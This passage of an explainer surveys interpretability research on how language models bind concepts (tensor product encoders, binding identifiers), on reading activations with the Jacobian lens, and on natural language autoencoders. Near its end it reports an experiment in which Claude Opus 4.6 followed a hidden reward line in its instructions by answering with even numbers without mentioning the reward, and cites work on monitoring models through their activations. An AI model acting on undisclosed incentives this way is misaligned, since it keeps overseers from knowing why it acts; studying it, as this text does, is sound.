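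A real activation is a list and not a table, and its entries have no obvious arrangement. The version that researchers fit to networks therefore writes the table out as one long list, multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b.$$

### Fitting the formula to activations

Zhang and McCoy tested how well this formula describes the activations of trained networks. They specified the fillers and roles by hand, and their encoder receives each text as a set of filler-role pairs. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to bring the encoder's output as close as possible to the network's activation, while the network stays fixed.

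Zhang and McCoy began with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, compress it into a single activation and then write it out again. They trained three kinds of recurrent network, one of each kind to copy sequences and another to reverse them. Each sequence had six items drawn from a set of 20 digits and numbers. All six networks performed their task perfectly, and when the compressed activation was replaced with the encoder's approximation, they still produced the entire sequence correctly 99.97% of the time on average.

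The encoders explained 94% of the variance on average. They explained only 83% for one of the reversing networks, but that network still made no mistakes with the approximation, so some of the variation in its activations had no effect on its output.

The other test used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Three of the models were embedding models, which summarise a text as a single vector for purposes such as search. The other three were language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and for these the encoder had to reproduce the activation at the full stop. The encoder explained 90–94% of the variance in the embedding models but 64–74% in the language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the figure is lower for the language models because they were not trained to summarise a sentence at its full stop.

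### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy then showed that four common interpretability methods should work if the formula is right. They built a version of each from the fitted encoder and compared it with the ordinary version.

**Analogies.** Changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" changes the activation by $W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}})\, r_{\text{subject}}^{\top}\big)$. The verb and object cancel out, so the difference is the same in every sentence. This is the "king" minus "queen" pattern applied to whole sentences. Adding the computed difference to one sentence's activation found the right target at least as often as the usual arithmetic with three activations. The sentences used in the arithmetic stayed among the possible answers, which made the test stricter than many earlier ones.

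A probe for the subject has to undo $W$, unbind the subject role, and compare the resulting vector with each noun's. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single matrix, a linear probe that needs no training. In one embedding model, this probe identified the subject 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a trained probe. In two other models, probes constructed this way were right at least 98% of the time for subjects, verbs and objects.

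The constructed probes also tended to fail where trained ones did. In one reversing network, a trained probe identified the first item only 59% of the time and the constructed one 57%, although the network always reproduced that item. The encoder's table has 4,096 entries and the activation has only 256 numbers, so it may be impossible to undo $W$ accurately.

Each feature of the constructed sparse autoencoders measures how well the filler unbound from one role matches one word, which gives 159 features such as "actor as subject". These autoencoders explained 92–99% of the variance, compared with 97–99% for ordinary ones. In the language models, the constructed autoencoders explained more variance than the encoder did, which is possible because an autoencoder receives the actual activation and the encoder receives only three words. The constructed features also matched word-role pairs better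 than ordinary features did, but ordinary training doesn't include a list of those pairs.

After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a language model should continue with "actor". Activation patching changes the answer to "linguist" by pasting in the right activation from a run that began with "the linguist". Zhang and McCoy avoided the second run by subtracting the vector for "actor" bound to the subject role from the original activation and adding the vector for "linguist" bound to the same role. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.9998 across all layers and 14 positions in the text. This edit only requires the encoder to get the difference between the two nouns right, so the variance it can't explain matters less.

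### Does the network reuse its word vectors?

These results are weaker evidence for tensor products than they look. The sentences use only 82 different nouns and verbs, and the encoder represents each with at least 128 numbers, so $W$ can give every word-role pair its own unrelated vector. The encoder could therefore fit a model that had separate concepts for "chef as subject" and "chef as object", and all four methods would work on that model too.

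To rule this out, researchers can withhold some pairs while training the encoder. If the network represents "professor" similarly in every role, the encoder can learn to encode "professor as subject" from sentences in which the professor is the object. Zhang and McCoy withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. In the embedding models, the encoder explained 95% of the variance for sentences with a withheld pair, compared with 97% for other new sentences. In the recurrent networks, outputs were right 94% of the time on average, but only 82% of the time in one network.

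McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on seven language models. The encoders did much better than guessing for all seven. If a network represented each word-role pair separately, an encoder could only guess the order of three words in roles it had never seen them in, and would be right one time in six.

Another approach is to give the probe too few parameters to learn an unrelated vector for every combination. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) tests this on the transformer trained on Othello games. Ordinary probes for that model use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (own piece, opponent's piece or empty). A probe that binds square vectors to state vectors reached the same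 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters. Compressing the ordinary probes to that size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board, although the probe was given no information about how the squares are arranged.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg have shown that the probes' directions share a structure, but they decline to claim that the model itself represents the board as a tensor product. The shared structure doesn't establish how the model computes with those directions.

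A network whose representations are built from reusable parts may still fail to handle new combinations of those parts. In the tests on sentences, the researchers withheld pairs only from the encoder, and the network's training data presumably included professors in both roles. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that networks may develop representations with reusable parts only for combinations that appeared in training.

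### Subject, agent or second word?

In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word, so the encoder's "subject" role could just as well mean "second word". McCoy and colleagues separated the two with more varied sentences, including passives and sentences with two clauses. They trained a decoder to write out the whole sentence from the activation at its full stop, then gave it the encoder's approximations of that activation instead. Roles based on a word's distance from the start and end of the sentence worked much better than roles based on grammar. The activation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order.

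The decoder did better with the approximations than with the activations it was trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, it reproduced 96% of sentences exactly from approximations and 71% from real activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model contains a noisy version of a symbolic structure and that the encoder removes the noise. That may be right, but the encoder also receives every word and its position, so its approximation can include information that the activation has lost.

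Word order alone doesn't determine who did what to whom. In "the author was saved by the lawyer", the author comes first but the lawyer does the saving. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentence vectors from four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. People judge "the lawyer saved the author" to be closer in meaning to that passive sentence than to "the author saved the lawyer". The similarity between the models' vectors depended on whether two sentences had the same grammatical form, not on whether the same person did the saving.

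Overall similarity is a crude measure, though. The two tables in the worked example describe opposite events, and unbinding tells them apart perfectly, yet their cosine is 0.93. But Denning and colleagues also looked for information about who did what to whom in subsets of the models' hidden units and found little. They did find it in some attention heads, regardless of the sentence's grammatical form.

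Better evidence that a language model uses grammatical roles comes from tasks in which GPT-OSS had to transform a sentence, for example by changing its tense. McCoy and colleagues fitted encoders to the activations at every token of the input, not only at the full stop, then edited those activations to change the role of one word. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the encoding of "polite" as a modifier of the object and added its encoding as a modifier of the subject. The model then responded as if "polite" had described the economists. Edits that moved adjectives this way succeeded 98% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit, including edits to arithmetic and computer code, was 90%.

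Edits that respected word order but not sentence structure mostly failed. Many attempts to change a word's role by editing only the activation at that word also failed, though the same kind of local edit could usually replace one word with another. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's position and to spread information about its role over many positions.

### Binding with labels

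If a model can keep information at separate positions, it may not need outer products at all. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's. They propose that the model adds a *binding identifier*, a vector that works like a coloured sticker, to the activations of the things that belong together. For the pair numbered $k$, the activations at the person $e$ and the country $a$ are

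$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the identifiers of France and Thailand. Before the swap, a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters answered at least 99% of questions correctly. After the swap it answered at most 3% correctly, as expected if the model now paired Alice with Thailand. Swapping the people's identifiers as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect. Exchanging the positions of the activations also had little effect, so the identifiers don't simply encode where a word is.

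Addition is enough here because each person and each country has its own activation. If the model added everything into a single vector, the total would be the same regardless of which person went with which country. Binding identifiers therefore can't explain how a single vector at a full stop distinguishes "the chef saw the actor" from "the actor saw the chef". The two accounts are compatible, since a model could use identifiers across positions and something like a tensor product within a single position.

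Identifiers don't fully explain how models link items across positions either. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which models used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that looking up an item by its place in the order works well at the start and end of a text but poorly in the middle, where models also rely on the item's partner and on a direct pointer to the item.

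A good fit doesn't identify the exact form of binding within a single vector. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major alternatives to tensor products, which combine fillers and roles by other kinds of multiplication, are special cases of the formula with $W$ and $b$. The encoder would therefore fit a network that used any of them.

### Can roles be discovered?

In all the tensor product experiments described so far, researchers chose the roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to assign them instead. It could give each word any of 50 unlabelled roles, and training rewarded assignments that made the formula fit.

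They applied this to a small recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into sequences of actions. With the learned roles, the approximation led to the right actions 95% of the time, compared with 44% for the best roles the researchers had devised by hand.

The learned roles were only numbers, so Soulos and colleagues still had to work out what each one meant. Role 30 occurred only with the word "and", and role 17 only in commands containing "after", which reverses the order of the two actions it joins. Most of the others marked a word's place within its half of the command. From such observations, the researchers wrote rules that exactly predicted the roles in 98.7% of new commands. This is discovery in a fairly strong sense, although they had assumed in advance that fillers and roles existed.

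The results were much less clear for four models that turn ordinary English sentences into vectors. Compared with treating the sentence as an unordered bag of words, the learned roles reduced the error by about 40% for one model, 21% for another and 7% for a third, and slightly increased it for the fourth. Soulos and colleagues saw little evidence in these results that the vectors represent how the words combine. They didn't try transformers, because their method needs a single vector for each sentence. The 2026 experiments used the vector at the full stop for this. They kept the roles fixed by hand, to study how models represent structure without having to discover which structure they represent.

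A sparse autoencoder needs no list of roles, but it adds its features together, so it can't distinguish a combination from its parts merely occurring at the same time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes PolySAE, a variant that also multiplies features together and uses about 3% more parameters on GPT-2 Small.

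## Reading the words a model is ready to say: the Jacobian lens

A sparse autoencoder produces unlabelled vectors, and someone has to work out what each one stands for. But a language model's unembedding vectors already have labels, because each belongs to a token. With the *logit lens*, an older technique, a researcher takes an activation from partway through the network, skips the remaining layers and uses these vectors to compute each token's score, or logit, as if the model had finished. This gives a ranked list of words.

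The logit lens works fairly well in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an activation near the end is already similar to the final one. In early layers, it lists mostly meaningless fragments, because the skipped layers would have changed the activation a lot. The model may store a concept along one direction early on and along another at the end. For example, an invented model with two numbers per activation might have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight". If an early layer stores the concept of a spider as (0, 1), and later layers turn this into (1, 0), the logit lens misreads the early activation as "eight".

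### Correcting for the skipped layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measure how a small change to an activation would change the model's final activations. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. If one nudges each of its numbers in turn and records how fast each number in a final activation responds, the resulting table is called a Jacobian. The *Jacobian lens* uses an average of these tables:

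$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average covers a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. It includes the effect on the current position and on every later one, so it also picks up words that the model might say only some time afterwards. The result is one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates what it would typically contribute to the final activation, and the unembedding turns this into scores. If $\gamma(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$, the token's lens vector is

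$$v_y = J_\ell^{\top}\gamma(y),$$

and, apart from a rescaling step, its score is the dot product of $v_y$ with the activation. In the invented model, $J_\ell$ exchanges the two numbers. The lens vector for "spider" is therefore (0, 1), which is how the early layer stores it. If the later layers changed nothing, $J_\ell$ would be the identity matrix and the result would be the logit lens.

Averaging separates the words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from those it makes more likely only in particular texts. Suppose that in 8 out of 10 texts, pushing an activation towards "spider" raises the score of "spider" by 1. In the other 2, which ask about legs, it raises the score of "eight" by 1 instead. The average effect is 0.8 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the lens ranks "spider" first.

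The *tuned lens* also corrects the logit lens, by training a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output, but it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. On a question that leads to "red" by way of Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A trained matrix learns whatever tends to accompany an activation, including conclusions that the model hasn't reached yet. The Jacobian lens uses the effect of a tiny nudge to the activation, which is too small to set off that further processing, so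 it mostly reveals what is already there.

The lens works without a list of concepts to look for or a second language model to label the results. The researchers do choose to make it linear and to average, and the vocabulary limits the possible labels to single tokens.

### The part of a concept that has a word

A model has more tokens than it has numbers per activation, so its lens vectors can add up to practically any activation, and in many different ways. To pick out a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* of a layer as all the sums of positive amounts of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. That is roughly how many were active above chance at a typical position in the middle layers. An activation's J-space component is a nearby sum of this kind, found by an algorithm. After subtracting what random vectors would explain, this component never accounted for more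 than 10% of the variance.

In one experiment, the team told their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model gave that answer. The team then measured how much of the activation lay along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model now answered "Rugby".

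To find out whether the rest of the activation could have done the same job, they needed vectors for concepts that didn't come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" some concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space component made up a median of only 6–7% of such a vector's variance. They repeated the swaps over 14 categories, including sports, countries and animals, with every change scaled to the same size:

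| What the researchers swapped | Target among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| Remainder, with the concepts' lens amounts held fixed | 0% |

The last row controls for the possibility that changing the remainder might cause later layers to compute the new concept and write its word into the J-space. The researchers clamped the relevant amounts to their values from the unaltered run, and the remaining effect disappeared, which suggests that it had depended on the J-space.

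A component with 6–7% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. Because the experiment scales the two parts to equal size, it compares how effective they are at that size, not how much each contributes in an ordinary run. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, it is also unsurprising that vectors chosen for their effect on the model's words can change which word it produces.

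But a lens vector does more than push the model to say its word. When the team added the "lightning" vector throughout a user's message, the model named lightning only at the point in its reply where it reported what thought it had detected.

### Words that never reach the page

A more demanding test is whether the model uses lens vectors for steps it never writes out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, and replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues got the answer implied by the swap 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

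These swaps resemble the one that turned Austin into Sacramento, but they need no transcoder. In successful trials, swapping the middle step started to work earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the swaps don't work merely because the "spider" vector contains some "8". If they did, both kinds of swap should start to work at the same depth.

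The team also built vectors for the middle steps without the lens, by averaging activations over texts that imply the same concept in different ways. The J-space component made up roughly 10–15% of the variance in these vectors. Swapping only that component changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, about as often as swapping the lens vectors. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, but this fell to 6% when the team held the lens amounts for the concept fixed. Apparently, later layers can often recover the word from the remainder, and the model then uses it.

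The lens can show the steps of silent arithmetic in order. The researchers asked the model to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" and then "seven" at successively higher layers, though the model wrote neither number. In the last few layers, it showed "edly", the next piece of text to copy.

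In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on which step it replaced, as expected if later layers calculate with it. The lens also showed that the model had merged "times 2" into a single concept, "doubled", which few people would have thought to look for. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" led to 70 again, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

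But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. The lens shows the sum but not how the model computed it.

### Suppressing the J-space

If the J-space carries intermediate steps in general, removing its contents should damage reasoning more than fluency. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal didn't just block its answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less at most positions, and it remained fluent. Where predictions changed, the model tended to replace a word that depended on the wider context with a generic one.

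Results on fourteen broader tasks were more mixed. The altered model did about as well as the unaltered Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage, but much worse on analogies, trivia, summaries, translation and sonnets. Summarising and translating aren't obviously reasoning, so it is only roughly right to say that the model loses reasoning and keeps fluency. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

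The team calls tasks that survive "automatic" and the rest "flexible". They admit they can't reliably predict which group a new task will fall into, and suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. Automatic processing would then bypass the J-space by definition.

More targeted swaps avoid this problem by testing two tasks that need the same information. For eight passages, the researchers replaced the name of the passage's language with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens for both tasks, but only the choice of author depended on it. A word in the lens is therefore evidence that the model has a concept available, though not that it is using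 the word for the task at hand.

### Using the past tense without naming it

The model can also use a property whose name doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same short passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which the model can get right only if it is sensitive to some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked it to name that property. Because the passage's tokens were identical, any difference in the lens at those positions had to come from the question.

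The model was given a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When asked for that word, it answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the top ten lens words anywhere in the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. Similarly, the model continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens, but the word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

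The team reports four more cases: British or American spelling, level of formality, singular or plural, and tone. In each, the name of the property appeared at few or no positions when the model only had to continue the text, and at several when it had to name the property. The continuation matched the property every time; for instance, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

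Six passages are a small sample, and a word missing from the top ten could still be weakly present. A larger experiment with 96 stimuli supports the same distinction. The researchers trained probes for four properties, including tense and programming language, and removed each probe's J-space component so that it could read only information outside J-space. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python made "python" much more active in the lens but hardly moved the probe, whereas real Python moved the probe strongly. Conversely, a sentence actually in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking.

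This is a problem for any attempt to read a model's concepts from the words it is ready to say. English has a name for the past tense, the model can produce that name when asked, and the tense affects what the model writes. A researcher with a probe could correctly describe the internal state as representing the past tense, but someone who had only the lens, and only the run in which the model continued the text, would see no sign of it. The lens can therefore support a claim that a concept is present much better than a claim that it is absent.

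The model can also bring a property into the J-space when a question calls for it. When it wrapped text at a fixed width, it must have been tracking the length of each line, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how long the line was, and replacing those in the forties with ones in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement didn't affect where it broke lines. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how information enters the J-space.

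The 90% or more of an activation outside the J-space also carries information, including grammar, layout and things that are harder to name. The team compared the J-space with the features of a sparse autoencoder. After they excluded features that mostly trigger one particular next word, no more than about 15% lined up with a few lens vectors. The rest included features for the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. Each of these takes a phrase to describe, and there is little reason for the model to have a single word ready for it.

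Nobody has established what the other 93% of a vector for an ordinary concept such as "lightning" contains. Part of it may be the same concept in a form that only certain computations use. Part may be error in the lens, since a token's lens vector only approximates whatever direction the model uses. Part may not affect the output, as Zhang and McCoy found for much of the unexplained variation in a network that reverses sequences. Variance measures how much an activation changes between texts, not how much information it holds or how much of it the model uses.

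### Is it a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. The team argues that the J-space does a similar job in a language model, but takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

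One prediction is that many different computations can read the same vector. When the researchers swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector in several questions, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 produced the intended answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for facts about countries and in none for relations between numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or its vectors for them don't match the lens's.

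A workspace should also have limited capacity. The figure of 25 active vectors overstates how much the model holds at once, since many of them are variations on one idea. After the model had read a few animals from a list of 80, the lens showed nearly all 80. When the list contained unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words already read, and one or two at any single layer.

In their contribution to the commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the result a landmark. They also note that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing.

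Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, separate three claims. They find strong evidence that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. They find suggestive but inconclusive evidence that these representations form one unified system, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The full theory also requires specialised modules that the workspace connects, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules.

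Their best objection is that the lens selects vectors for their effect on later output, so we should expect these vectors to have large effects inside the model too, even if each acts by a separate route. This could explain why the model's layers of neurons amplify lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, which the team had treated as a sign of a shared channel. The swaps in reasoning are less vulnerable to this objection, because a vector that had large effects on everything wouldn't reliably change eight legs to six. The swaps show that the model uses particular vectors as particular concepts, but it could do this without a single workspace.

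### Replications and limits

Nanda and two colleagues tried the lens on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and averaged over 25 texts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The multilingual tests worked, and swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a less capable model.

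The two-step questions also seemed to work at first, but swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a general direction for capitals, swapping "France" also swaps part of "Paris", so the swap could work even if the model didn't take two steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that the middle step matters earlier than the answer, which counts against this explanation for Claude, but it could still hold for Qwen.

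A LessWrong post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports a clearer failure. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and using 150 texts instead of 30 hardly helped. This result is less damaging because Gurnee and colleagues also found that their lens predicts the next word worse than the other lenses do, which they attribute to its not skipping ahead. But the post reports that the lens also did worse on the task where its own theory implies it should do better. The method may need a model large enough to do several steps of work before it answers. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, did reproduce a small example on an open model.

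Even in Claude, the lens shows little that makes sense in the first third of the layers. The model may not yet have anything it could put into words, or it may store such content in a form that an average over so many later layers can't recover. A test that doesn't use the lens suggests that the model's representations do change at about that depth. Researchers fed the model a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, it switched abruptly to one country or the other.

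An activation can also be split into lens vectors in more than one way. The vectors overlap, and the algorithm picks them one at a time, so it can pick one that is only close to the right one. In the arithmetic example above, it sometimes found 26 or 29 while the model was still computing 21, and the researchers grouped these together by hand. The lens also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the legs belong to the spider or that there are eight of them, just as a plain sum of "chef" and "actor" doesn't show who saw whom.

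The most obvious limit of the Jacobian lens is that it can show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". As a partial remedy, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 common words by averaging the activations at points where each word would naturally come next. This "template lens" handled long words about as well as short ones. When they used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, much as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

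How a model's designers split up text thus partly determines what the lens can find. Qwen's vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda and his colleagues noticed that several tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared in the lens's output for ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry without a title. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model recognised the ambiguity less often. In one hand-picked example, the model originally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but after the change it listed the health benefits of eggs.

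## Translating activations into English: natural language autoencoders

Several teams have trained a second language model to read an activation and describe it in English. A sentence can express things that a list of single tokens can't, such as that a user writes like a native Russian speaker or that a poem's next line should end in "rabbit".

### Readers that answer questions

The first models trained to read activations answered questions about them. For LatentQA, researchers collect activations from conversations they already know something about, usually because they put that information in the prompt. For example, the prompt might tell an assistant to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The researchers could then pair the activations with a question about how the assistant engages the user and an answer that mentions paradoxes. They insert the activations into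 a reader, often a copy of the model under study, and train it to give such answers.

Activation Oracles extend this training to yes-or-no questions and to guessing the text before or after the activation. As Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token. After the second layer, the oracle's own vector $r$ at that position becomes

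$$r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $h$ is the activation to be read. The rescaling gives the inserted activation the same length as $r$.

Researchers can train such readers only on facts they already know, and someone has to think of the right question. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked one oracle to explain an assistant's answer about bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

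### A round trip through English

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, needs no questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

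1. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation $h$, suitably rescaled, takes the place of one token's vector in this prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It receives the description and nothing else, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its last activation into a guess at $h$.

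Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h).$$

Here AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The activation $h$ and its reconstruction both have length 1, so the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine. If $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.96 and the squared distance is 0.08.

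This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. An unmodified copy of the model produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never encountered one there. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Training therefore begins with a warm start. For each excerpt of ordinary text, Claude Opus 4.5 lists the four or five features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the model's activation at the end of the excerpt, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the list. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained is typically 0.3–0.4.

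After the warm start, reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer further. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor's error determines the reward for each. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, so training makes the two descriptions with errors below 0.4 more likely and the other two less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. For the Claude models the team studied, the fraction of variance explained rose to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

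This is a form of discovery, because nobody gives the system a list of concepts to find. But the researchers chose the layer, and Claude's lists supplied the format, much of the vocabulary and a sense of what is worth mentioning. Claude wrote those lists from the text, without seeing the activations.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible end for the next line before writing any of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same line to Claude Opus 4.6. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned rabbits and a joke about one, which suggests that Opus 4.6 also plans ahead.

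To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers took the difference, $\Delta$. They then changed the activation at the line break to

$$h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. When $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, however, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation completely with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had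 located the plan.

Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", the added vector might just promote that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the code. Adding the resulting vector made odd answers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The original behaviour is fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

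Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice of number, but argue that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers. The edit would affect any of these in the same way.

### Tracing strange behaviour to its source

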